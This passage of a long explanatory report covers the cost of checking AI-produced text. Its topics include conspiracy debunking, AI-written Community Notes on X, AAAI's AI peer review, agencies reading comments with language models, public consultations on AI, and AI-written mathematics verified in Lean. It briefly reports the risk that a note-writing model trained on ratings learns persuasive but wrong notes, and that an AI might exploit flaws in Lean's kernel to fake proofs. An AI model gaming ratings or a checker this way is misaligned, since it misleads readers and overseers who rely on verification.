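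*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the conversations worked by changing one feature at a time. In the first of two new experiments, 1,290 American adults rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4. The table shows the main versions of the conversation.

| What changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (as in 2024) | 10.9 |
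| The AI informed people without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| The AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The researchers said beforehand that the AI would try to change people's minds | 9.1 |
| The AI tried to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did detectably worse than the original. With about 130 people assigned to each altered version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so it may have missed smaller ones.

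The second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, tested whether a conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points after one about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. A single message that answered the person's stated reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with an uncertainty range of 58% to 101%.

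This is encouraging for anyone who has to answer false claims, because changing believers' minds is usually the slowest part of the work. A model can write one tailored message for almost nothing, and the message can be short, since the shorter conversations worked at least as well as the originals with about a third fewer claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political issues, by contrast, the AI lost its advantage over human debaters when it had to write less and more slowly.

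But most participants still believed their theory afterwards. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 17% in the first experiment and 23% in the second were below it after the original conversation. The researchers measured belief straight after the conversation, so these two experiments don't show how long the change lasted. Participants had also told the model exactly why they believed the theory, which a stranger reading a false post won't do.

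The same technology can spread conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models told to promote a theory changed beliefs about as much, on average, as models told to debunk one. But debunking had roughly three times as much effect on what people were willing to post on social media, which the study suggests may give debunkers an advantage when both sides use bots. When the study included conversations in which a model refused to promote a theory, debunking had 28 times as much effect, but a campaigner can avoid refusals by choosing a more compliant model.

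### AI-written fact-checks on X

In Community Notes, a system on the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting AI write notes while only people rate them. X began doing this in September 2025.

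The algorithm that scores the notes predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i_u* is how generous the user is, and *f_u · f_n* is how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. The note's score, *i_n*, captures what these terms don't explain. A note that only one political side likes gets a low score because the viewpoint term accounts for its good ratings. The algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome this, so even an excellent note stays hidden if too few people rate it.

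Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, and the advantage was much smaller among right-leaning raters. But only 13.1% of the AI notes were shown publicly, compared with 18.0% of the human ones.

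Timing explains at least part of the difference. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so human notes often came first and collected more ratings (a median of 51, compared with 22). When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better than the human ones.

X's staff treat volunteers' ratings as the scarce resource, so an AI writer that wastes volunteers' time may submit fewer notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that each AI writer has a daily quota based on its recent record. The writer's score is the number of its notes that raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by the total. A writer that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit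 500.

The company's main AI writer also discards most of its drafts. In June 2026, it wrote notes for 76,787 posts from X's largest list of candidates, but kept notes for only 8,981 of them after software predicted how people would rate each note. It can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings if they are bad. It produced 41% of all notes proposed on X and 52% of those shown publicly, while its notes received 22% of the ratings. The number of notes shown each day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% in about a year.

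These are the company's figures for its own product, and they measure whether people found notes helpful, not whether the notes were true. Li and colleagues warned that a model trained to earn good ratings might learn to write persuasive but wrong notes. X has since trained one of its models on such ratings. To guard against this, a rater has to check the sources, which takes longer than reading the note.

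The number of raters may also fall. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports on research that found declines in contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes in the three months after X introduced its chatbot Grok. Another Indicator article found that eight AI accounts were writing half of the notes. Volunteers might lose interest in a project that a few bots dominate, and if they stopped rating notes, nobody would see the ones the bots wrote.

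### A conference where AI reviewed every paper

The AAAI conference's trial of AI reviews involved much more reading, with 22,977 papers at the full review stage. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, the system reviewed them all in less than a day for less than $1 per paper. OpenAI covered the cost by donating computing credits. At the four hours per review assumed earlier, people would have needed about 92,000 hours to write the same number of reviews.

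The system examined each paper in five stages, including one that checked its mathematics and one that assessed its importance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. It gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewer.

The organisers received 5,834 responses to a survey in which authors and committee members rated human and AI reviews. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They did worse on the other three: they overemphasised minor issues, contained more technical errors of their own and gave slightly more unhelpful suggestions. Respondents chose to take part, and authors may have resented the human reviews more because those came with scores.

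About 47% of committee members said the AI had raised concerns that a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. In written comments, members most often complained that it judged a paper's novelty and importance badly.

The organisers also had a language model plant 783 errors in published papers. Their system found about 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model given one simple instruction. It found 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the significance errors. The test doesn't show how many false criticisms the system also made, and authors have to answer false criticisms too.

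AAAI showed that AI can produce useful reviews very cheaply, but the trial didn't save reviewers any work. It gave everyone another review to read, and some respondents complained about its length. To save reviewers' time, a conference would have to replace some human reviews with AI reviews and accept that the AI would miss some of what those reviewers would have caught.

### How a model reads a docket

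Agencies could save much more time, since many comments repeat each other. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. Their method shows how software can turn a pile of comments into a list of arguments:

1. A program groups near-identical texts by comparing samples of their wording.
2. A language model reads one comment from each group and extracts its claims.
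3. Another model converts each claim into a set of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the program can find claims about the same part of a proposed rule.
4. A more careful model checks the likely matches and discards wrong ones.

The researchers used the same approach to link agencies' replies to the comments they answered. They tested it on the 2017 net neutrality docket, where the FCC had cited some comments individually. The software recovered 88% of about 1,200 known links.

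The first step would treat AI-written comments with varied wording as separate texts, so the later steps would have to group them. This takes more computing but little human time, if officials can trust the result.

At least seven federal agencies say they use AI to help analyse comments. Some officials want AI to write the rules too. According to ProPublica, a presenter told Transportation Department staff that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations.

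### Why a reader that counts comments rewards flooding

In *AI-Generated Regulation*, a study for the American Enterprise Institute, Raso (2025) tested this idea on a rule from the same department. The rule required airlines to refund baggage fees when bags arrived late. It drew about 29 comments, including 14 from airlines and four from consumer groups. Raso gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the proposal and all the substantive comments and asked it to draft the final rule, then repeated the exercise with only four comments, two from airline associations and two from the consumer side.

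| | Refund due on domestic flights after | Refund due on international flights after | The clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department's proposal | 12 hours | 25 hours | the passenger arrives |
| Department's final rule | 12 hours | 15 or 30 hours, depending on flight length | the passenger arrives |
| AI draft, all comments | 18 hours | 30 hours | the passenger reports the bag missing |
| AI draft, four submissions | 12 hours | 15 hours | the passenger arrives |

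When the model was given all the comments, every important change it made to the proposal favoured the airlines. When it was given the balanced set, its draft was closer to the real rule, though harder on airlines that fly long routes. Raso concluded that the model was too sensitive to the number of comments on each side, when agencies are supposed to weigh how persuasive the comments are.

The study is suggestive but small. It covers one rule and a model that is now old, and removing most of the airlines' comments may also have removed some of their arguments. A cleaner test would keep the arguments fixed and change only how many comments repeat them.

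If the number of comments on each side affects a model's output, flooding becomes worthwhile. Suppose the model's draft favors each side in proportion to its share of the comments. The airlines sent 14 of the 18 comments that came from airlines or consumer groups, or 78%. Ten more comments for the passengers would have made the numbers equal, and at a tenth of a cent each they would have cost one cent. The airlines could then have sent another hundred for ten cents. Each side would have a reason to keep sending comments as long as the benefit of one more exceeded its cost, and the department would learn nothing new from them.

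Copies of the same comment could influence an AI reader more than human officials, because the AI reads every copy and officials never get to most of them. An agency could avoid this by first grouping comments that make the same argument, then showing the model each argument once without saying how many people made it.

### Whether models group comments reliably

This remedy depends on good grouping. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four language models sort 1,260 comments on a proposal about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. The models' average accuracy at telling supporters from opponents ranged from 93% to 96%, measured against 150 comments the researchers had labelled themselves.

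The four models agreed much less about what the comments argued. When they could describe each comment's main theme in their own words, all four agreed on only 18 of the 1,260 comments (1.4%), even after software merged labels with similar meanings. When they had to choose from 17 categories written by experts, they agreed on 29.9%. Their choices matched the researchers' for 41% to 70% of the comments, depending on the model.

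Some of this disagreement is reasonable, since one comment can make several points. A shopkeeper who wrote that fresh food would spoil was complaining about both waste and the burden on small businesses. A human reader changed 21 of their own 40 labels after seeing the models' labels. Still, the models were best at counting supporters and opponents, which an agency doesn't need, and less consistent at identifying the arguments it has to answer. An agency that relies on one model may give officials a different list of arguments than another model would have produced.

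Spangher and colleagues found another reason for caution when they asked models how 558 proposed rules should change. When the models had no instructions to imitate particular groups, only 18% to 30% of their claims matched one made by a real commenter. Most models' answers agreed most often with those of government or industry commenters and least often with those of labour unions. About 60% of one model's claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and its claims rarely drew on personal experience.

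This experiment tested models as commenters. A model that can't predict what a union will say may still summarise the union's letter accurately. Raso found that Claude's summaries generally captured the major points, even though the rule it drafted was poor. The bias that Spangher and colleagues measured would matter most if a model selected which of 500 arguments to include in a ten-page summary.

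### The case that both costs will fall together

Many of these weaknesses may be temporary. Raso's model was from 2024, and Costello and colleagues used GPT-4 in their first new experiment. Newer models will probably group comments better and find more errors in papers. The people answering arguments get each improvement at about the same time as everyone else.

The answering side can also manage with costs higher than production costs, as long as it can afford them. Checking a news article in VEX-Bench cost 17.86 cents on average. At that price, an agency could check all 44,821 comments on the digital assets rule for about $8,000, or a million comments for about $179,000. If the whole cost, including search fees, fell 13-fold in a year, checking a million comments would cost less than $14,000. Legal comments may be harder to check than news articles, but even several times that price would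 be small beside the cost of the staff.

Faster checking would also ease the shortage of human hours. In the earlier example, a team with 10 hours a week had to leave 90% of 300 claims unanswered even though drafting took no time, because a person spent 20 minutes reading and checking each one. If AI did most of that work and left the person with two minutes per claim, the same team could answer all 300. Li and colleagues suggest shortening the human part by having one AI model attack a note and another defend it while a person judges between them.

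The answering side also has some advantages. It can answer a repeated argument once, and it often sets the rules, as X does with its quotas. A large number of false claims may also give it more chances to notice that something is wrong, as happened in Britain's vaping consultation.

This case is strong for drafting, sorting and routine checks. But where each claim still takes two minutes of a person's time, a sender can increase the number of claims from 300 to 3,000, and the team will again leave 90% unanswered. Senders can also test their drafts on the same models that read their submissions. Some respondents to AAAI's survey worried that authors would start writing papers to suit the AI reviewer.

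### What the answering side still has to do

An agency remains responsible for its reply even if a machine wrote it. If an AI summary leaves out a significant objection, a court is unlikely to excuse the agency because the software made the mistake. Zank reports in *The IRS may turn to AI to tackle deluge of public comments* that the IRS has no policy on AI-written comments, and that its lawyers are still working out whether an AI tool would meet the legal requirements for reviewing comments. A careful official would want to check a summary against at least some of the comments, which takes human time.

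Dismissals need more checking when a mistake would do more harm. If X's software rejects a good draft, one misleading post may go without a note. If a court wrongly rejects an emergency application, someone may be left without money for food. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 160 deserve to win, about the share who won at least partly in Hesse. A program that rejects every weak application but also 5% of the sound ones would wrongly reject eight people. To be sure of finding them, the court would have to read all 848 rejected applications, which would take up most of the time the program had saved.

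Many disputes also depend on facts that aren't in the text. A model can search the web for a cited paper, but it can't tell from a letter whether a tenant's ceiling leaks or whether the person named at the bottom agreed to send it. Someone has to visit the flat or ask the person. AI could have helped the South Coast air district write to everyone named on the emails about gas heaters, but the district would still have needed them to reply.

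## Public consultations and company reports on AI

Governments also ask the public how to regulate AI itself. In these consultations, AI companies comment on rules for their own products, and they can use their newest models before anyone else. This would give them a strong advantage if the number of comments decided the outcome. In the main American consultation of 2025, however, the number of comments had little visible effect, and most came from individuals worried about what AI companies were doing.

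### The comments on the AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) took public comments from 6 February to 15 March. The first total to circulate was 8,755, in a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan*. The government released the comments on 24 April. The final total is 10,068, the number in the online archive *Comments Received in Response to*, run by NITRD, a federal programme that coordinates computing research. Officials had removed duplicates before the release, so readers can't tell from the archive how many identical letters a campaign sent.

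The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to sort the archive. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counts 9,313 submissions from individuals, about 12 times as many as from everyone else. About 40% of the individuals were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. About 95% of their submissions concerned AI and copyright, and many were about the effect on artists. IFP described more than 90% as negative, extremely short and lacking substance. It found most of the detailed policy ideas in 721 submissions from organisations, which contained 4,784 separate recommendations.

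OSTP limited each submission to 15 pages, according to 4As, a trade association for advertising agencies. Tech Brew reports in *Everybody has opinions on Trump’s forthcoming AI Action Plan* that OpenAI used all 15. A page limit is sensible when some commenters have better writing tools than others, because it stops a company from using its tools to send more text than a small charity can. But OSTP can't have enforced the limit strictly, because some submissions ran to more than 40,000 words.

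### Who read them, and how

One person could have read all the comments before the White House published the plan on 23 July. *Listening at Scale* (Meyers, 2025) puts the archive at 4.5 million words, or eight to ten weeks of full-time reading, and OSTP had more than 18 weeks between the deadline and publication. OSTP also had no duty to reply, because the plan is advisory and agencies have to respond to significant comments only when they make regulations.

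The White House doesn't appear to have explained how officials read the comments or whether they used AI to do it. Its *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, who took the "huge volume" of comments as a sign of the plan's importance. Meyers's software classed 86% of the same comments as negative.

Meyers works for Microsoft and was demonstrating its products. The software summarised and scored every comment in about 90 minutes, and the whole job, including the programming, took less than four hours. Meyers chose the models by having another AI model grade their summaries of a sample, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than a check by a person.

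Other outsiders also used AI to read the archive, and they disagreed about how much of it had substance. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort the comments by type of sender and general outlook on AI. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo assigned the same type of sender about 99% of the time and the same outlook about 85% of the time. The researchers also had Gemini discard comments without meaningful policy input, such as "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" Gemini discarded 485 comments, whereas IFP described more than 8,000 as lacking substance.

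Both judgements are defensible, because someone who writes two angry sentences about AI companies copying artists' work has expressed a view on policy without proposing a way to carry it out. An official who asked an AI model for the substantive comments could therefore get about 95% of the archive or less than 20% of it, depending on how the instructions defined "substantive".

### What can be traced into the plan

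The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with the comments from 755 organisations. The plan includes several common requests, such as training for workers, more energy for data centres and cooperation between government and industry. It omits three others, which were guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. The plan therefore does not address the subject of roughly 8,800 individual submissions.

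*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) uses software to compare the topics in the comments with those in the plan. It concludes that the plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and represents individuals' concerns less well. The consumer group Public Citizen goes further and says that Big Tech wrote the plan.

The comparisons don't show that companies' comments shaped the plan, which might have looked much the same without them. Trump's order had already made American dominance in AI the goal in January, and the request for comments asked how to avoid "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. A company that asked for light regulation was agreeing with a decision the administration had already made.

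The companies didn't get everything they asked for, either. OpenAI and Google wanted federal law to override state laws on AI, according to Just Security, but an action plan can't do that by itself. Under the plan, agencies would consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend some federal money, and the FCC would assess whether state rules interfere with its work. Both companies also wanted the government to protect their use of copyrighted material for training. Trump expressed some sympathy for that view in a speech, but the plan left the question to the courts.

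Researchers can look for the influence of comments on an ordinary regulation by comparing the proposal with the final rule. Spangher and colleagues did this for thousands of rules and found that agencies adopted wording from about 11% of the comments on provisions they revised and from 26% of those on provisions they added. OSTP asked open-ended questions instead of publishing a draft plan, so nobody can make the same comparison for the AI Action Plan.

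The number of comments does not explain the weak response to individuals. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied three earlier consultations on AI, which drew 326 comments in the United States, 510 in Australia and 73 in Colombia. Officials could have read any of these sets in a few weeks at most, but Aaronson and Moreno found that all three governments did little to show they had listened.

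### Whether AI wrote the comments

Nobody appears to have measured how many of the 10,068 comments were written with AI. Anyone could run a detector on the public archive, but many of the comments are too short for reliable results. Many were also angry as well as brief, which suggests that the people who wrote them hadn't asked a chatbot for a persuasive policy submission. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can also write short, angry comments on request.

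Measurements of other American consultations vary widely. In the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, the detector Pangram classed 91% of 144 comments on two telecommunications proposals as fully human-written and only two comments as fully AI-generated. (Claude wrote the article, as its introduction discloses.) The detection company Originality.ai reports in *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes was Likely AI* that AI probably wrote nearly a third of the comments on changes to student aid.

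The two tests used different detectors, which may explain part of the gap. The commenters also differed. The telecommunications proposals attracted mainly companies and trade groups, whose lawyers were writing such documents long before chatbots existed, while student aid affects millions of people who have never written to an agency. The AI Action Plan attracted both kinds of commenter, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for it.

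Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) provide a little evidence about AI use on the government's side. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, they ran Pangram on public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. They found signs of AI writing in four of the sources by 2026, but none in OSTP's news releases or in AI-related documents in the *Federal Register*. However, they had only 18 OSTP releases from 2025 and 2026, and press releases would not show whether officials use AI to read comments.

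### Britain's consultation on copyright and AI

Between December 2024 and February 2025, Britain held a consultation of about the same size on how copyright law should apply to AI training, the subject most individual American respondents had written about. The government's preferred option would have let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out.

| | US AI Action Plan | UK copyright and AI |
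|---|---|---|
| Responses | 10,068 | 11,520 |
| Main concern | Copyright, in about 95% of individuals' submissions | Licences for all AI training, backed by 88% of online respondents |
| Who read them | Not disclosed | About 80 officials, without AI |
| Result | Plan contains nothing on copyright | Government dropped its preferred option |

After the consultation closed, the government promised that a person would read every response without using AI or other automated tools. DSIT's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the Intellectual Property Office, which handles copyright policy, set up a taskforce of about 80 existing staff. Each had about 144 responses to read. If a response took half an hour to read and code (an illustrative figure), each official spent about nine working days on the job. More than 3,000 responses followed templates from campaign groups, and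 software could have grouped many of these in minutes. The extra work allowed the government to say that no machine had decided which responses mattered, an assurance of some value to artists who were complaining about AI.

Only 3% of online respondents to the UK government's consultation on copyright and AI supported the government's preferred option, which it abandoned in March 2026. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites as reasons the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and fast-moving events in the industry and abroad.

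The responses probably mattered more here than in the United States, but their number alone doesn't explain the decision. Copyright had become a major subject of debate in Parliament while the consultation was open. Some AI companies and researchers also disliked the option, because they thought other countries had looser rules. The campaign stopped a change in the law, but the government did not adopt the option that 88% had chosen. It postponed reform and promised to collect more evidence.

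### Checking what companies report about their models

AI companies also publish long documents that the public must either check or take on trust. They usually release a major new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, its risks and how the company tested it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, had 120 pages, nearly three times as many as the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months earlier. Some disclosure is now compulsory. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) cites California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for developers of the most advanced models.

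A 120-page report takes four hours to read at two minutes a page. A journalist or a small charity can manage that several times a year, and a chatbot can help find the important passages. Checking the report's results is much harder. Suppose a company reports that its model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests. To confirm this, an outsider needs the requests, the rules for scoring the answers and the version of the model the company tested. A chatbot can't supply any of these, though it can flag numbers in the report that don't match.

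Companies have some good reasons to withhold their test prompts, since a list of dangerous requests could help someone who wants to make them. Google told OSTP that mandatory disclosures could give malicious users "a roadmap" for getting round safeguards, and it also wanted to protect trade secrets. But withholding the prompts also makes it hard to tell a weak test from a thorough one.

A few outside organisations get more access. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute and the American nonprofit METR have tested some companies' models before release. They generally rely on the companies' cooperation, and they can't repeat every test in a long report.

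An outside auditor with access to internal records could find out whether a company ran the tests it described and whether it left out bad results. If the auditor published the findings, nobody else would have to repeat that work.

An audit's value would depend on its terms. A narrow audit might confirm that a company has a testing procedure without checking any test results. If companies hire their own auditors, as is normal in financial auditing, the auditors have a reason to avoid offending their clients. A company could also drop a voluntary audit. EPIC argues that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others failed to keep earlier voluntary pledges, and that state laws became necessary as a result.

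### Who gains when writing and reading get cheaper

AI could help small groups take part in these debates on more equal terms. In the Harvard project, Carvão and two undergraduates classified a whole national consultation within about two months. IFP put the recommendations it extracted into a free searchable database. Before language models, only an organisation with many staff could have done either so quickly.

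In an experiment for *Whose Voice Counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) asked people to write comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model's help. The model's help made writing easier for people at every level of education, and raters gave the AI-assisted comments higher marks. But the help didn't improve people's understanding of the policy, which still depended mainly on their education.

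That gap matters if officials ask a follow-up question, or if the model has misread the proposal and the user can't tell. Arsenault and Kreps also say that groups already well represented in rulemaking might use the models more effectively. A company lawyer can spot a bad legal argument in a draft and ask for a better one, while an illustrator writing to the government for the first time may send whatever the chatbot produces. The illustrator's comment could also leave out personal experience, its most useful part, because the models Spangher and colleagues tested rarely drew on it.

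For consultations, the hopeful view has better support so far. The companies didn't overwhelm the public with text, and anyone with a modest budget can now read every submission. Safety reports are different because the companies hold the evidence as well as the writing tools. A company can use AI to add another 50 pages of test results to a system card with little effort, and outsiders have to take any result they can't reproduce on trust.

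## Checking AI-written research in mathematics and AI safety

A mathematical proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, whereas outsiders can't check a safety report without the company's test prompts and records. If someone writes the proof in a precise enough language, a computer can do most of the checking. Mathematicians therefore have a better chance of keeping up with AI-written arguments than tax officials or judges do. AI now does some research on AI safety too, but no computer can settle most claims in that field.

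### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI listed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. One 199-page paper is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. It rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip where they might have been.

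According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. If an expert needed a 40-hour week to check each manuscript (an illustrative figure), checking all 722 would take one person about 15 years. In practice, no one person could check them all, because they cover so many specialised fields.

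OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. By 10 October another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematical research at this level.

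The manuscripts build on each other, so one mistake can invalidate several papers. For example, one paper settles Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers had a 2% chance of containing a fatal error, the chance that at least one did would be about 6%.

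None of the three withdrawn papers came with a formalized version, one that a computer could check. OpenAI had warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release.

### What Lean checks

In formal proof checking, a computer verifies every step of a proof. Lean is the language mathematicians use most for this, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). A mathematician writes the theorem as code, usually with definitions from a library called Mathlib, and then writes the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted. If a wrong sign makes a step invalid, Lean rejects the proof.

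An author can still cheat in Lean by writing "sorry" in place of part of the proof, or by adding an unproved assumption as an axiom. Lean can report both, so a reader can quickly rule them out.

Until recently, translating a paper into Lean took so much work that few mathematicians tried it. Taylor now gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own results. Someone who wants others to believe a theorem can therefore do most of the checking in advance, which a campaigner writing to a public office has no reason to do.

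Lean can save readers a great deal of time. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines of code. At 40 lines a page and two minutes a page, reading it would take more than 10,000 hours. But the theorem itself fits in two lines, and someone who trusts Lean to check the proof needs to read only those lines and the definitions they use. In the symbols used earlier, *a* now depends on the length of the statement, however long the proof is.

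Running the check can take some effort too. In the Xena post, a Lean expert whom Anthropic had asked to look at the code describes trying to compile it and running out of memory. Anthropic then gave the expert temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Until the code compiled there, the expert declined to say whether Anthropic had succeeded.

### Whether the code states the right theorem

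About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code, which a computer can check, but the code doesn't always include the paper's main result. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts around 38, or 13%, for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, and has said it will add more.

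Code can also state the wrong theorem by accident. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

$$a^n + b^n = c^n \quad \text{for } n \geq 3$$

Xena shows a version in Lean that looks right but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be any natural number. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

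A slip in the other direction would be harder to notice. If someone accidentally added a condition that no numbers satisfy, the theorem would be trivially true because it applied to nothing, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Only a person who knows what the theorem should say can catch this mistake.

How long that takes depends on the subject. The formal statement of OpenAI's zeta function result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so there is little room for error. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because the library lacks some of the definitions it needs.

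Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed to state the theorem are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. The Xena author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a garbled version would probably have been false.

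In mid-November, Xena reported that nobody had systematically run these tests on OpenAI's release, but saw no reason to expect failures. The results with Lean code are therefore probably right, and the remaining doubts take little work to settle where the statements are short.

### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

A correct formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. They found that the formal proof, written in Lean, did not correspond to the written one. An AI model may change the argument when it has to produce code that Lean accepts.

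They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in written mathematics is, in general, harder than the halting problem (determining whether a given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. The study gives several examples of mismatches, but the proof concerns what an AI system would have to handle in principle, not how often one mistranslates an ordinary paper.

If the formal statement is right and Lean accepts a proof of it, the theorem is true even if the paper's own argument has a gap. That is enough for someone who only needs to use the theorem, but someone who wants to learn why it is true may be studying a faulty explanation that Lean has not checked.

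### Bugs in the checker

Readers also have to trust Lean's kernel, which is itself software. Lean's creator writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that AI agents have become very good at finding flaws in the kernel. Some people worried that an AI model under pressure to prove something might exploit such a flaw instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen any agent attempt this without being asked.

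Lean's developers have responded by adding independent checkers, so that a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in all of them. Breitner supervised AI models that wrote one of these checkers, con-leche, and proved its checking method logically consistent. It can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in Lean in November, mathematicians rechecked it with con-leche and had to do very little of the checking by hand.

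### The mathematicians' complaint

Many mathematicians were unhappy with OpenAI's release even where the results were right. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) said in *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* that mathematicians had not asked for the work. It called the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power".

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go further and call it industrial pollution. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, which depends on limited human attention. They now expect that attention to run out as AI produces proofs faster than people can absorb them.

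Results that are mostly correct aren't "noise". A proved theorem, unlike a false security report, is useful even when few people have read the proof. According to Leech and colleagues, other researchers have already built on the zeta function result, and four other papers in the release cite it. But DeMillo and Lipton are right that checking a proof by machine doesn't give anyone an understanding of it.

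The set theorist Asaf Karagila, well known for caring about the Partition Principle, ran into this difficulty with a paper on it. *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics* (Karagila, 2026) describes the manuscript as unclear, with odd terminology and lemmas that don't seem to belong. Karagila can usually skim a set theory paper and get a good idea of what is going on, but a brief look at this one wasn't enough. The Lean code was enormous, and Karagila knows little about using Lean.

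In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this belief basically an appeal to authority. Friedman won't claim to know that OpenAI's results are true without studying them personally. That standard is demanding, since mathematicians have long relied on referees for results outside their own fields, but a researcher does need to meet it to extend a proof or teach it.

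Authors used to do much of this checking before anyone else saw a paper. AGMAI, an advisory group that received more than 600 replies to a survey on the subject, reports in its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), that mathematicians expect authors to understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. OpenAI listed only itself as the author of its papers and left readers to find any remaining errors in the unformalised ones.

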